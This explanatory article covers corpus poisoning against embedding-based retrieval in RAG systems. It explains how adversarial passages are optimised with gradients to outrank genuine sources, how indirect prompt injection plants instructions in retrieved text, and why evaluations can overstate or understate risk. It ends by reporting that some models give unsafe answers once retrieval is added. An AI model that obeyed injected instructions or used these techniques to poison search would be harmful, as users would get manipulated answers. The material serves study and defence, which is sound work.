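# Adversarial text against embedding-based retrieval and its effect on language models

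## How embedding search decides what a language model reads

Embedding-based retrieval ranks texts by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Many language models now answer from documents found by this kind of search, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to *Explaining retrieval-augmented generation* (Rijo, 2026), Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT search and Perplexity all use RAG. Adversarial text is text that someone has worded to rank high for chosen questions, whether or not it answers them. Anyone who succeeds at this controls part of what the model reads before it answers.

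Since 1 February 2026, the fee for setting up a company in the United Kingdom has been £124 by post and £100 online. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) relays a case from two officials at the UK's Department for Business and Trade in which Google's AI overview, asked about the cost of setting up a charity, gave £40 by post and £13 online. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers the company question from a collection of six passages but reads only the three that its search ranks highest. The official fees page and an accountant's guide give the current fees, an undated blog post and a forum reply give £40 and £13, and the other two passages are about charity trustees and parking permits. If the search returns the official page, the guide and the charity page, the only fees in the prompt are correct. If it returns the blog post, the forum reply and the charity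 page, the only fees in the prompt are wrong, and a model that follows its sources will repeat them.

### From texts to vectors

A dense retriever is a search model that ranks passages by the similarity of their embeddings to the query's embedding. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a standard example, known as DPR. It consists of two neural networks. The query encoder turns a question into a vector of 768 numbers, and the passage encoder turns each passage into another vector of 768 numbers. (Some later retrievers use a single network for both jobs.)

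Encoding questions and passages separately saves a great deal of computation. The passage encoder can process the whole collection once, in advance, so only the question needs encoding when it arrives. A network that processed the question and a passage together could measure the match more precisely, but it would have to run on every passage for every question, and DPR's collection held 21 million passages. Separate encoding also means that a passage's vector depends only on the passage's text, and the system fixes it before anyone asks a question.

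The encoders learn by contrastive training. Each example contains a question, a passage that answers it, and several that do not, and training adjusts both encoders so that the right passage scores higher than the wrong ones. In DPR, the wrong passages for each question were the passages that answered other questions in the same batch, plus one that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer.

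The score itself is usually the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²)

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product; otherwise, longer vectors also tend to get higher dot products. The retriever then returns the k passages with the highest scores, a step called top-k selection.

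The ranking is quick to compute by hand if each vector has two numbers instead of 768. In this example, the question about company fees has the vector (0.80, 0.60), and the six passages have the invented vectors below, all of length 1.

| Passage | Vector | Products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fees page | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.480 + 0.480 | 0.96 |
| Undated blog post | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.768 + 0.168 | 0.94 |
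| Accountant's guide | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.800 + 0.000 | 0.80 |
| Forum reply | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.000 + 0.600 | 0.60 |
| Charity trustees | (−0.28, 0.96) | −0.224 + 0.576 | 0.35 |
| Parking permits | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.480 − 0.480 | 0.00 |

With k = 3, the model reads the official page, the blog post and the guide. Two of these give the current fee and one gives the wrong fee. Then someone adds a seventh passage that repeats the £13 figure and has the same vector as the question, (0.80, 0.60). It scores 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00, takes first place and pushes the guide down to fourth, so two of the three passages the model reads now give the wrong fee. The six original passages and both encoders are unchanged. The scoring includes no check on whether a passage is true, up to date or even readable, so an attacker can look for wording by its score alone.

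The choice of similarity measure can also change the ranking. If the encoder had given the guide the vector (2.00, 0.00), which is twice as long but points in the same direction, its dot product would have been 1.60, ranking it first, even above the added passage, while its cosine would have stayed at 0.80.

### Searching by shared words

The older alternative is lexical search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less to the score for each repetition of a word, and adjusts for passage length. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrated the difference with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered by a passage containing the phrase "the villain Sauron". Lexical search has little basis for matching that passage to the question, whereas a dense retriever can place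 "bad guy" and "villain" close together.

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, Karpukhin and colleagues found an answer in DPR's first 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to DPR's 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage, so they reused its words. Each method does better on some questions, and many systems run both.

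### The stages of a full system

Before any search, the operator cuts the documents into short pieces called chunks. DPR used blocks of 100 words. A cut in the wrong place can lose the correct answer, so *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tried chunks of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded whether the answer was still there after chunking at each size. A subtler loss occurs when a chunk contains a whole sentence but no longer shows what the sentence is about. In Rijo's example, a passage states that revenue grew by 3%, but the company's name is in another chunk.

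To build the index, the passage encoder then computes a vector for every chunk, and a database stores the vectors with the text. Comparing a query with every vector in a very large collection would be slow, so most indexes use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only promising regions of the space and occasionally misses a close match.

At question time the system embeds the query and looks up the nearest chunks, often running a BM25 keyword search in parallel. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry to a research evaluation of RAG systems, is typical of current practice. It combined BM25 with embeddings of 256 numbers and merged the two result lists by reciprocal rank fusion, in which a passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the lists in which it appears, where r is its rank in each list. A passage that comes first in the embedding list but is missing from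 the BM25 list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A passage in 40th place on both lists scores 2/100, or 0.020, and so ranks higher. Because this method favours text that both searches find, a passage that ranks high only in the embedding search is at a disadvantage.

Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), which describes a system for querying building data, gives the usual reason, which is that joint reading ranks passages more accurately than comparing embeddings. The extra computation is manageable because the reranker processes only a shortlist. In *Multimodal Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Document Understanding using Open-Source SLMs* (2026), dense and keyword search each contribute 75 candidates,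 and the reranker keeps three for the language model. How much a reranker helps depends on how much its scoring differs from that of the first search. The *Systems-Level Analysis* reordered its candidates by the cosine similarity of embeddings, which is close to the signal that had selected them, and found little measurable effect.

Prompt assembly is simple. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) joined the top five chunks in document order, put them under the heading "Context", added the question and told GPT-5 to answer based on that context. Some systems also remove duplicates or prefer recent sources at this point, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. Retrieval changes only the input to the generator, the language model that writes the answer, and leaves its weights the same.

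In web-scale search, the assistant seldom passes the user's own words to the index. It usually splits the request into several searches that it words itself. Rijo cites an analysis of five million such searches, collected in April 2026, which found that ChatGPT ran about 2.1 searches per prompt and Gemini 3 roughly nine. An outsider who wants a page to rank high must therefore guess at wording the model produces out of view, though each extra search also gives the page another chance to appear.

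### Corpus poisoning and write access

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the searched collection to manipulate results, without changing any model. Earlier researchers had altered single passages to shift their rank for one query or a handful. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attempted the harder task of inserting a few new passages that the retriever would return for a broad range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. The inserted passages are called adversarial passages, and the attacker optimises their wording to rank high for the chosen queries.

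Corpus poisoning is easily confused with training data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the material a model learns from. That damage ends up in the model's weights, where it can remain until the developer retrains the model. Corpus poisoning leaves the weights unchanged. It can begin to work as soon as the system indexes the new passage, affects only questions for which the system retrieves it, and ends when the operator deletes the passage. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates the two by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning relies on "training data control", while "resource control" covers documents and web pages that a model takes in at runtime. The same web page can be used for both attacks if one crawler collects it for training and another for a search index. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2026 list of top risks makes a similar distinction, with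 separate entries for "data and model poisoning" and "vector and embedding weaknesses", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

Who can write to a collection varies widely, and on the web anyone can publish a page. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly used manipulated overviews to pass himself off as an American football player, in a scheme that took $1.3 million from dozens of women.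 These cases show that people can easily add text to the web and that planted text can appear in answers, but not that embedding search retrieved it or that anyone optimised the wording against a retriever. A page on an obscure subject may come up simply because it has no competitors.

Wikis and forums also accept text from strangers, although moderators may remove it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate, which it calls conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's shared files are closed to the public, but an employee or anyone with a stolen account can add a document to them. If a firm indexes incoming email or customer tickets, outsiders can add text to its collection too. In all these places, the attacker typically has what *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) calls insert-only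 access, which means they can add text but cannot read or delete what is already there.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker's position depends on both write access and knowledge of the models. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the attacked model's weights and can compute exactly how a change of wording affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights. White-box access to a retriever is plausible because many operators use embedding models that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG application from Nvidia whose default retriever is public.

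"Black-box" has more than one meaning in this literature. Tran and colleagues normally use it for an attacker who can send queries and see which documents come back. Zou and colleagues use it for a much weaker attacker, who cannot even query the retriever, so a success rate under one definition is a poor guide to the other. Intermediate access is called grey-box, for instance when an attacker can obtain embeddings through a paid interface but cannot see the weights. A RAG system also contains at least two models, so an attacker may well have white-box access to the retriever and only black-box access to the generator. An attacker without the weights can still optimise a passage against another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

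The usual measure of attacks on retrieval is the top-k success rate, the share of test queries for which at least one adversarial passage appears among the first k results. If an attacker plants ten passages and at least one reaches the first 20 results for 300 of 1,000 test queries, the top-20 success rate is 30%. This rate counts first place and twentieth place equally, even though a passage in twentieth place never reaches a generator that reads only three or five passages. It also doesn't measure what the model then writes.

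### Two separate hurdles

Zou and colleagues describe two conditions that an attacker's passage must meet to produce a particular answer. The retrieval condition is that the search returns the passage for the question, and the generation condition is that the passage, once in the prompt, leads the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would be almost unbeatable on similarity but would give the model no information. A persuasive false article would never be retrieved if its vector were far from the question's. Zou and colleagues note that the passages of Zhong and colleagues rank high for many questions but, being largely meaningless strings of words, do not steer a model to a chosen answer.

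If a planted passage can act only through the prompt, the overall chance of success is a product:

P(answer changes) = P(passage reaches the prompt) × P(answer changes, given that it is there)

If a passage reaches the prompt for 80% of questions and changes the model's answer in a quarter of those cases, it changes 20% of all answers. The second rate can vary for the same passage, because it depends on which other passages are retrieved with it, what the model learned in training, and how much the model relies on the text in its prompt.

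A passage can clear the second hurdle in two ways. It can present a false claim as evidence, like the blog post with the £13 fee, or it can contain an instruction, such as a line on a supplier's web page telling any AI system to leave competitors out of its comparison. The second method is called indirect prompt injection, in which the generator may follow instructions hidden in retrieved text as if the user had given them. NIST traces the weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel, so nothing in the form of the input reliably marks a retrieved sentence as data rather than an instruction. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user who asked the question.

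Futurism reported that Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT all repeated Germain's ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. It is unclear whether Claude's search missed the page or the model read it and disbelieved it, and the two explanations would lead to quite different conclusions about its safety. A larger comparison by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, leaves the same question open. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that, when tested on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. To tell whether retrieval or the model made the difference, testers have to record the retrieved passages as well as the final answer.

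## Optimised text and the comparison with altered images

The idea of optimising an input against a neural network comes from image recognition, where researchers spent years altering photographs to fool classifiers before Zhong and colleagues planted their first passages in a search collection. Researchers who study retrieval attacks use much of the same vocabulary and the same basic tool, the gradient. The two kinds of attack differ in several ways, some of which help the attacker.

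### Pixel changes that flip a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network label it differently. They found one for every image they tried, and a person could hardly see it. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised a set of photographs correctly but labelled all the altered versions as ostriches. Random noise was far less effective. A digit classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after the team added so much noise that people could barely read them, but it got none right when the digits were altered by optimisation, even though they stayed legible.

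Some of the altered digits also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, including networks trained on different examples. Across six models, the error rate that one model's altered digits caused in another ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such changes are easy to find. The gradient lists how fast the network's error would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. A computer can calculate it in one pass back through the network, and the attacker can then use it to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

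Each movement can be tiny because the effects add up. Take the simplest kind of model, whose output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in the harmful direction, the output changes by

change in output = ε × m × n

If, for example, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the output of a model with 100 input pixels shifts by 0.1. With 100,000 pixels it shifts by 100, although no pixel changes by more than 0.01. Random noise raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to apply. In their best-known demonstration, they altered a classifier's label for a photograph by changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

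They also tried to remedy this with adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training examples. On handwritten digits, it cut one network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The retrained network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

### From pixels to tokens

An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts, but can only change text in whole tokens, for example by replacing "fee" with "cost". The model turns each token into numbers before processing it, so an attacker can still compute a gradient. But the gradient describes the effect of very small changes to those numbers, and swapping a token changes them by a large amount. The gradient therefore only estimates which substitutions are promising, and the true effect of a swap can be quite different.

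*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that the estimate is good enough to be useful. Its method, also called HotFlip, uses the gradient to rank possible substitutions instead of running the model on each one. HotFlip caused confident errors on more than 90% of news stories in a test on a classifier that read them letter by letter and sorted them by topic. In one case, changing a single letter moved a report on a South African township's 100th birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech". People's median accuracy in sorting the same stories fell only slightly, from 87.5% on the originals to 85.7% on the altered versions.

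Changing whole words proved harder. If an attacker replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the meaning changes, so the classifier should change its label too. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only substitutes with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under these limits, they found only 41 successful changes of one or two words, covering 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

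Zhong and colleagues adapted HotFlip to retrieval. They used the gradient to raise a passage's similarity to a set of questions, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues had used it to raise a classifier's error. Zhong and colleagues could not simply reuse existing attacks on image search, because those adjust continuous pixel values and words are discrete. HotFlip had been limited in replacing whole words by the need to preserve the text's meaning. A newly planted passage has no original meaning to preserve, so any word may replace any other.

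*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) describes another complication with text, which is that a model's tokens do not match the written text one to one. If an attacker optimises a list of tokens and submits it as text, the retriever may split that text into different tokens, and the passage may score much lower than the attacker expected.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks, which are attacks on the safeguards of language models, are harder to optimise than attacks on image classifiers. One reason is that text is discrete. The other is that no formula defines a "harmful" answer, so the attacker has no exact quantity to maximise. Corpus poisoning does not share this second problem, because a retriever ranks passages by a number that anyone with its weights can compute. In this respect, corpus poisoning is more like attacking an image classifier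 than jailbreaking is.

### One passage for many questions

The quantity that Zhong and colleagues maximise is the passage's average similarity to a set of sample questions. If the questions have vectors q₁ to qₙ and the passage has vector a, the average is

(q₁ · a + q₂ · a + … + qₙ · a) / n = q̄ · a, where q̄ = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The two sides are equal because adding up the dot products with *a* gives the same result as adding up the vectors first and then taking the dot product with *a*. The attacker therefore has a single target, the mean vector q̄ of the questions, however many questions there are. If all passage vectors have length 1, the best possible passage vector points in the same direction as q̄. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, aimed at the mean and cut the computing time for one passage from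 four hours to 15 minutes. Success rates were slightly lower on two retrievers and generally higher on three.

One passage can match several questions more closely when their vectors point in similar directions. Two questions with vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, have a mean of (0.8, 0.4), which has length √0.80, or about 0.89. Dividing the mean by its length gives the direction (0.89, 0.45), whose cosine with each question is 0.89. Two unrelated questions, with vectors at right angles such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Its direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the cosine with each question is only 0.71. For n questions all at right angles to one another, the cosine is 1/√n, which falls to 0.50 for four questions and 0.10 for a hundred.

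Wide topics are therefore harder to cover, and averaging can even weaken the attack. Suppose the best genuine passage scores 0.80 on each question. In the first pair, a passage in the mean direction scores 0.89 and ranks first for both questions. In the second pair, it scores 0.71 and ranks first for neither. A passage pointing at (1, 0) would have ranked first for that question with a score of 1.00, even though its average over the pair is only 0.50. The attacker wants a high rank on as many questions as possible, and the average score is a proxy for that. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that the vector with the best average is not guaranteed to be the best attack. The usual solution is to plant several passages, each aimed at a group of similar questions.

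Ben-Tov and Sharif also measured how much less effective the attack becomes when the attacker has to write actual text. They placed the ideal mean vectors directly in the index, with no text behind them, and compared the results with those of their optimised passages. When the targeted questions all concerned one concept, such as Harry Potter, the passages achieved most of the ideal vectors' success on every retriever tested. This suggests that the discreteness of text hinders a capable white-box attacker fairly little on narrow topics. Variety among the targeted questions matters more, since the attack became harder and needed more passages as the questions became more varied.

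An item can rank first in retrieval even when its cosine with the query is well below 1. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) pursued the same objective by altering images. They attacked systems that find images for a written caption by placing text and images in one embedding space. On the ImageBind model, the average cosine between a caption and its correct image was only 0.311. Images altered to approach the mean of the captions reached an average of 0.392, so they were typically closer to a caption than the correct image was. An altered image optimised on 100 random captions ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most successful unaltered image ranked first for 102.

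### How far the comparison holds

The image attacks work under a limit on how much each picture may change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would face such a limit. They sorted attackers by how freely they can choose the input, from someone who must make an undetectable change to a given input to someone who may submit anything. They could not find a convincing real case that required undetectable changes. For example, a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and spammers who send images to evade email filters create them from scratch.

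Like a spammer, an attacker who plants a passage can choose its text freely. Any string of words will do if the aim is only to disrupt the search, but a passage that has to carry a message leaves the attacker less text to optimise. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect on Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled questions. With ten unrestricted passages, the attack reached the first 20 results for 98.1% of test questions, but when each passage had to open with a fixed conspiracy claim, the figure fell to 59.6%. With a single passage, it fell from 84.2% to 11.7%.

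The limit on pixel changes also guaranteed that the correct answer stayed the same. Without it, someone could repaint a cat as a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right. Free text has no such guarantee. A passage may rank first because it answers the question well, so its rank alone can't show that anything went wrong. Somebody has to judge whether the passage is relevant and true. Losing the limit also makes defence harder. Rando and colleagues point out that bounded changes gave vision researchers something definite to train against and, in some cases, to prove guarantees about.

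Another difference from altered images is that a planted passage competes with every other passage in the collection, possibly millions of them. A classifier labels each image on its own, using boundaries already fixed by training. In the company-fees example, the official page scored 0.96, the blog post 0.94 and the guide 0.80. A planted passage scoring 0.85 would rank third and reach the prompt. If the collection held one more good page on company fees, scoring 0.90, the same planted passage would still score 0.85 but would rank fourth and be left out of the prompt.

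In tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, the ranking of altered images depended heavily on the results they competed with. On ImageBind, the altered images ranked first for 85.1% of written captions. When the queries were photographs of birds and the collection held other bird photographs, they ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though they reached the top ten for 87.7%. The team conjectures that images lie much closer to one another than to texts in the embedding space, so the genuine results score higher and are harder to displace.

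Losing first place is also less final than losing a label, because the right result can still be returned lower in the ranking. In the caption experiment, adding one altered image cut the share of captions that ranked the right image first from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share that ranked it in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. A system that passes only the top result to a model would usually pass on the wrong image, but if it passed on ten, it would usually include both, and the outcome would depend on how the model weighs them.

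The two fields are more alike when one attack is meant to work on many inputs. *Intriguing properties* fitted each change to one image, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported a single faint pattern that causes errors on most images when added to them, including images not used to make it. The nearest equivalent in text is a passage that ranks high for questions the attacker has never seen. The passage is easier to use because the attacker plants it only once and users supply the questions, whereas the universal pattern has to be added to every image the attacker wants misread. Whether one passage is enough depends on the retriever. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, a single passage succeeded on more than three quarters of unseen questions against Contriever and on almost none against DPR.

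Optimised text and altered images are less alike in how well they transfer between models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques known for about a decade to optimise images against public models, then showed them to six commercial assistants, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests of mistaken identity and of evading filters for explicit images. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues' adversarial passages succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a closely related retriever, and never on a retriever of a different family. Images do not always transfer either. In the caption experiments, altered images made without access to the target ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind but only 0.2% on AudioCLIP.

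An altered photograph looks normal to people, while optimised text often looks like nonsense. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), which tested retrievers built from large language models, found that the optimised documents often mixed several languages and writing systems. A Wikipedia editor would probably delete such a passage on sight, and an automatic filter for unnatural text might catch it.

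However, the user of a RAG system may see only the answer and not the retrieved passages that contain the optimised text. The image attack on commercial assistants has to be invisible because the user sees the same picture as the model. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their passages on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, where the planted text entered the prompt without appearing in the chat. Optimised text is therefore mainly at risk of being discovered by moderators, operators and filters.

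### Weak attacks and apparent robustness

After 2014, researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers, many of which seemed to work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven seemed strong because attackers could not use their gradients. Some of these processed the image with steps that can't be differentiated, and others added randomness. Standard attacks, which follow the gradient, found few images that fooled the classifier, even though such images still existed. With attacks that worked around the missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, and four of the seven ended with an accuracy of 0%.

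One of the two remaining defences, a form of adversarial training, stayed at 47% accuracy on small colour photographs under attack, as its developers had claimed, so not every defence fails. A low attack success rate alone does not establish whether the model is robust or the attack is poor. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later tests had found weaker than first reported.

Some test results show that an attack is weak. An attacker with the model's weights can do anything an attacker without them can do, so if attacks without the weights produce more errors, the attack with them must have missed something. Similarly, an attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) checked attacks on language models more directly. It first used brute force to find prompts that were certain to produce a given output,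 then tested whether the usual attacks could find any such prompt in the same search space. Since a solution was known to exist, any failure was due to the attack.

The same problem has turned up in retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the attack of Zhong and colleagues against nine retrievers, with one passage for each known question and a fixed message at the start of every passage. They compared it with a crude method that fills the passage with the question itself, and with their own stronger attack. These are the shares of questions for which the passage reached the first ten results on two of the retrievers:

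| Retriever | Earlier optimised attack | Repeating the question | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-T5 | 27% | 57% | 100% |
| E5 | 35% | 59% | 100% |

In the first column alone, GTR-T5 looks like the most robust of the nine retrievers. The second column casts doubt on that, because careful optimisation should not do worse than copying out the question. Ben-Tov and Sharif traced most of the shortfall to the mismatch between tokens and text. Their own attack avoids the mismatch and put the planted passage first for every question on all nine retrievers, so the apparent differences in robustness on this task disappeared.

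Published figures can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Zhong and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.5% for one passage against a version of Contriever trained on web searches. Li and colleagues reran the original code and got 48.4%, and they suspect a typo in the first paper. For fifty passages against DPR, the rerun gave a lower rate than the original, 7.0% instead of 18.8%.

Researchers in other fields were still making this mistake in late 2026. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examined defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's training images. Researchers had kept testing new defences with the same fixed attacks, which made the defences look more protective than they were. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which planted worst-case test examples during training, found systematic weaknesses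 in image defences that the standard tests had missed.

For corpus poisoning, this means that a success rate near zero is much harder to interpret than a high one. If a passage reaches the top results for 80% of questions, the retriever is at least that vulnerable under the conditions of the test, and a better attack can only raise the figure. Zhong and colleagues also optimised fifty passages against BM25, and none reached the first 20 results for any test question. Each passage targeted a broad group of questions, and the optimisation had produced little more than one repeated word. The result is good evidence that this attack does not work on BM25, but much weaker evidence that BM25 would resist an attacker who knows the question in advance and copies its rarest words into a page, as search-engine spammers have long done.

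## Four views on where the weakness lies

To change an answer, a planted passage has to enter the collection, rank high in the search, survive any later filtering and then influence the model. When such an attack succeeds, some researchers blame the retriever, some the generator, and some the people who decide what goes into the collection. Others argue that the published tests overstate the danger to working systems.

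### The retriever rewards text that answers nothing

A dense retriever is trained contrastively on ordinary questions and passages, which doesn't guarantee how it will embed strings that nobody would normally write. Some of those strings lie closer to a question than any real answer does, and Zhong and colleagues found such strings with a fairly basic search.

Two further results suggested that the weakness was general. Contriever also retrieved passages optimised for Google queries in response to most questions about finance and most questions from online forums. Every single-vector retriever in the study, including those trained on labelled questions, failed on at least half the test questions once the collection contained 500 planted passages among millions of real ones. BM25 was unaffected. Zhong and colleagues concluded that operators should consider safety before deploying dense retrievers.

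Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that earlier studies hid how badly retrievers can fail by using weak attacks and unrepresentative targets, either one known question or every question at once. They see a real attacker as more like a search-engine spammer, who wants a message to appear whenever someone asks about a particular subject, such as a public figure, but cannot predict the exact wording. Against that kind of target, a handful of passages was enough to reach the top results for most questions. They also linked vulnerability to the retriever's design. Models were easier to attack if they ranked by dot product rather than cosine, or if their vectors crowded into a narrow part of the space. If design makes a difference, developers can make retrievers less vulnerable.

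Ben-Tov and Sharif assume an attacker who knows the retriever's weights, which critics regard as unrealistic. They reply that anyone could download seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time, and that one popular small model had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. Closed models can leak, or an attacker can reconstruct them through queries. A worst-case test also gives defenders a strong attack to design against, even if few attackers could match it. Their attacker is otherwise quite limited, with insert-only access to the collection.

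### Laboratory tests leave out parts of the system

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, object that most attack studies use a simplified system that indexes each document whole, runs one embedding search and passes the top results straight to the generator. Working systems usually split documents into chunks before the search and rerank the results after it, and an attack that doesn't account for these steps can fail at either one.

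Chunking causes trouble because the vector of a whole document reflects all of its text. After the cut, each chunk has its own vector, and wording that raised the score as a whole may end up scattered across several chunks. Nie and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio:

signal retention rate = highest similarity of any chunk to the question / similarity of the whole document to the question

Suppose a planted document scores 0.90 as a whole, but its best chunk scores only 0.36, or 40% as much. Splitting the document therefore drops it below a genuine chunk that scores 0.70. In tests, three published attacks typically kept about a third of their signal at the smallest chunk size.

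The reranker is the other obstacle, because it tends to give higher scores to coherent passages that contain an answer. Text optimised only for embedding similarity may be neither coherent nor informative, so the reranker can drop it from the shortlist even if it ranked at the top of the first search.

The chunking argument is weaker against short passages. Zhong and colleagues used passages of only 50 tokens, which would fit inside a typical chunk, so chunking alone is not a reason to dismiss their results. *Confundo* (2026), which also criticises simplified tests, notes that existing attacks work on documents too short for chunking to matter.

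The realism argument also concerns what the attacker knows. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* tested passages optimised on one retriever against others the attacker could not access, and found this "largely ineffective". Zhong and colleagues, whose 2023 study raised the alarm, had seen much the same and expected attacks on unknown models to be difficult. Their result is one of the better reasons for calm, and Ben-Tov and Sharif supply another by showing that Contriever, which many of these studies attack, is unusually vulnerable. Results on Contriever are therefore weak evidence about other retrievers.

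Collections also differ in how vulnerable they are. In a preliminary case study with documents from a network security company, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that passages carried over unchanged from another collection failed completely, while passages adapted to the company's documents succeeded. This seems at odds with the success of Zhong and colleagues' passages across subjects. The discrepancy may be partly due to Contriever's weakness or to differences between the attacks.

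None of these critics calls the threat negligible. Nie and colleagues later designed an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, and it remained effective. However, their attacker knows more than most outsiders, because it either has public models of the same type as the target's or can see the reranker's scores. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* limits its reassuring result to attackers with no access. *Semantic Chameleon* recommends combining keyword and embedding search, but reports that an attack aimed at both partly succeeded. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) takes a similar position, judging by its title.

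*Confundo* starts from the same complaint but concludes, more worryingly, that simplified tests miss the "true risk". An old attack may look stronger in a simplified system than in a real one. But if researchers test only that attack on a full system, they will underestimate an attacker who designed for the full system from the start.

### Safety training does not carry over to retrieved text

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tests harmful questions that users ask directly, with no adversarial text planted in the collection. The system searches English Wikipedia with BM25, which does not use embeddings. Eight of the eleven models showed markedly different safety behaviour with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers, even though the retrieved paragraphs were usually harmless. Neither poisoned text nor embedding search could explain the change, so An and colleagues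 looked for the cause in the generator.

An and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from a mismatch between training and use. Developers mostly train and test refusals on questions that arrive without documents. In a RAG system, the model receives several passages and an instruction to answer from them. This resembles an ordinary summarising task, and the model may treat the topic as acceptable because the documents discuss it. An and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

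A sample of the unsafe answers showed two patterns. In some, the model misused harmless information. For example, it turned a document about the reasons for climate change denial, and ways to counter it, into a misleading speech promoting denial. In others, the model ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful material from its training that it had withheld when asked the same question without documents.

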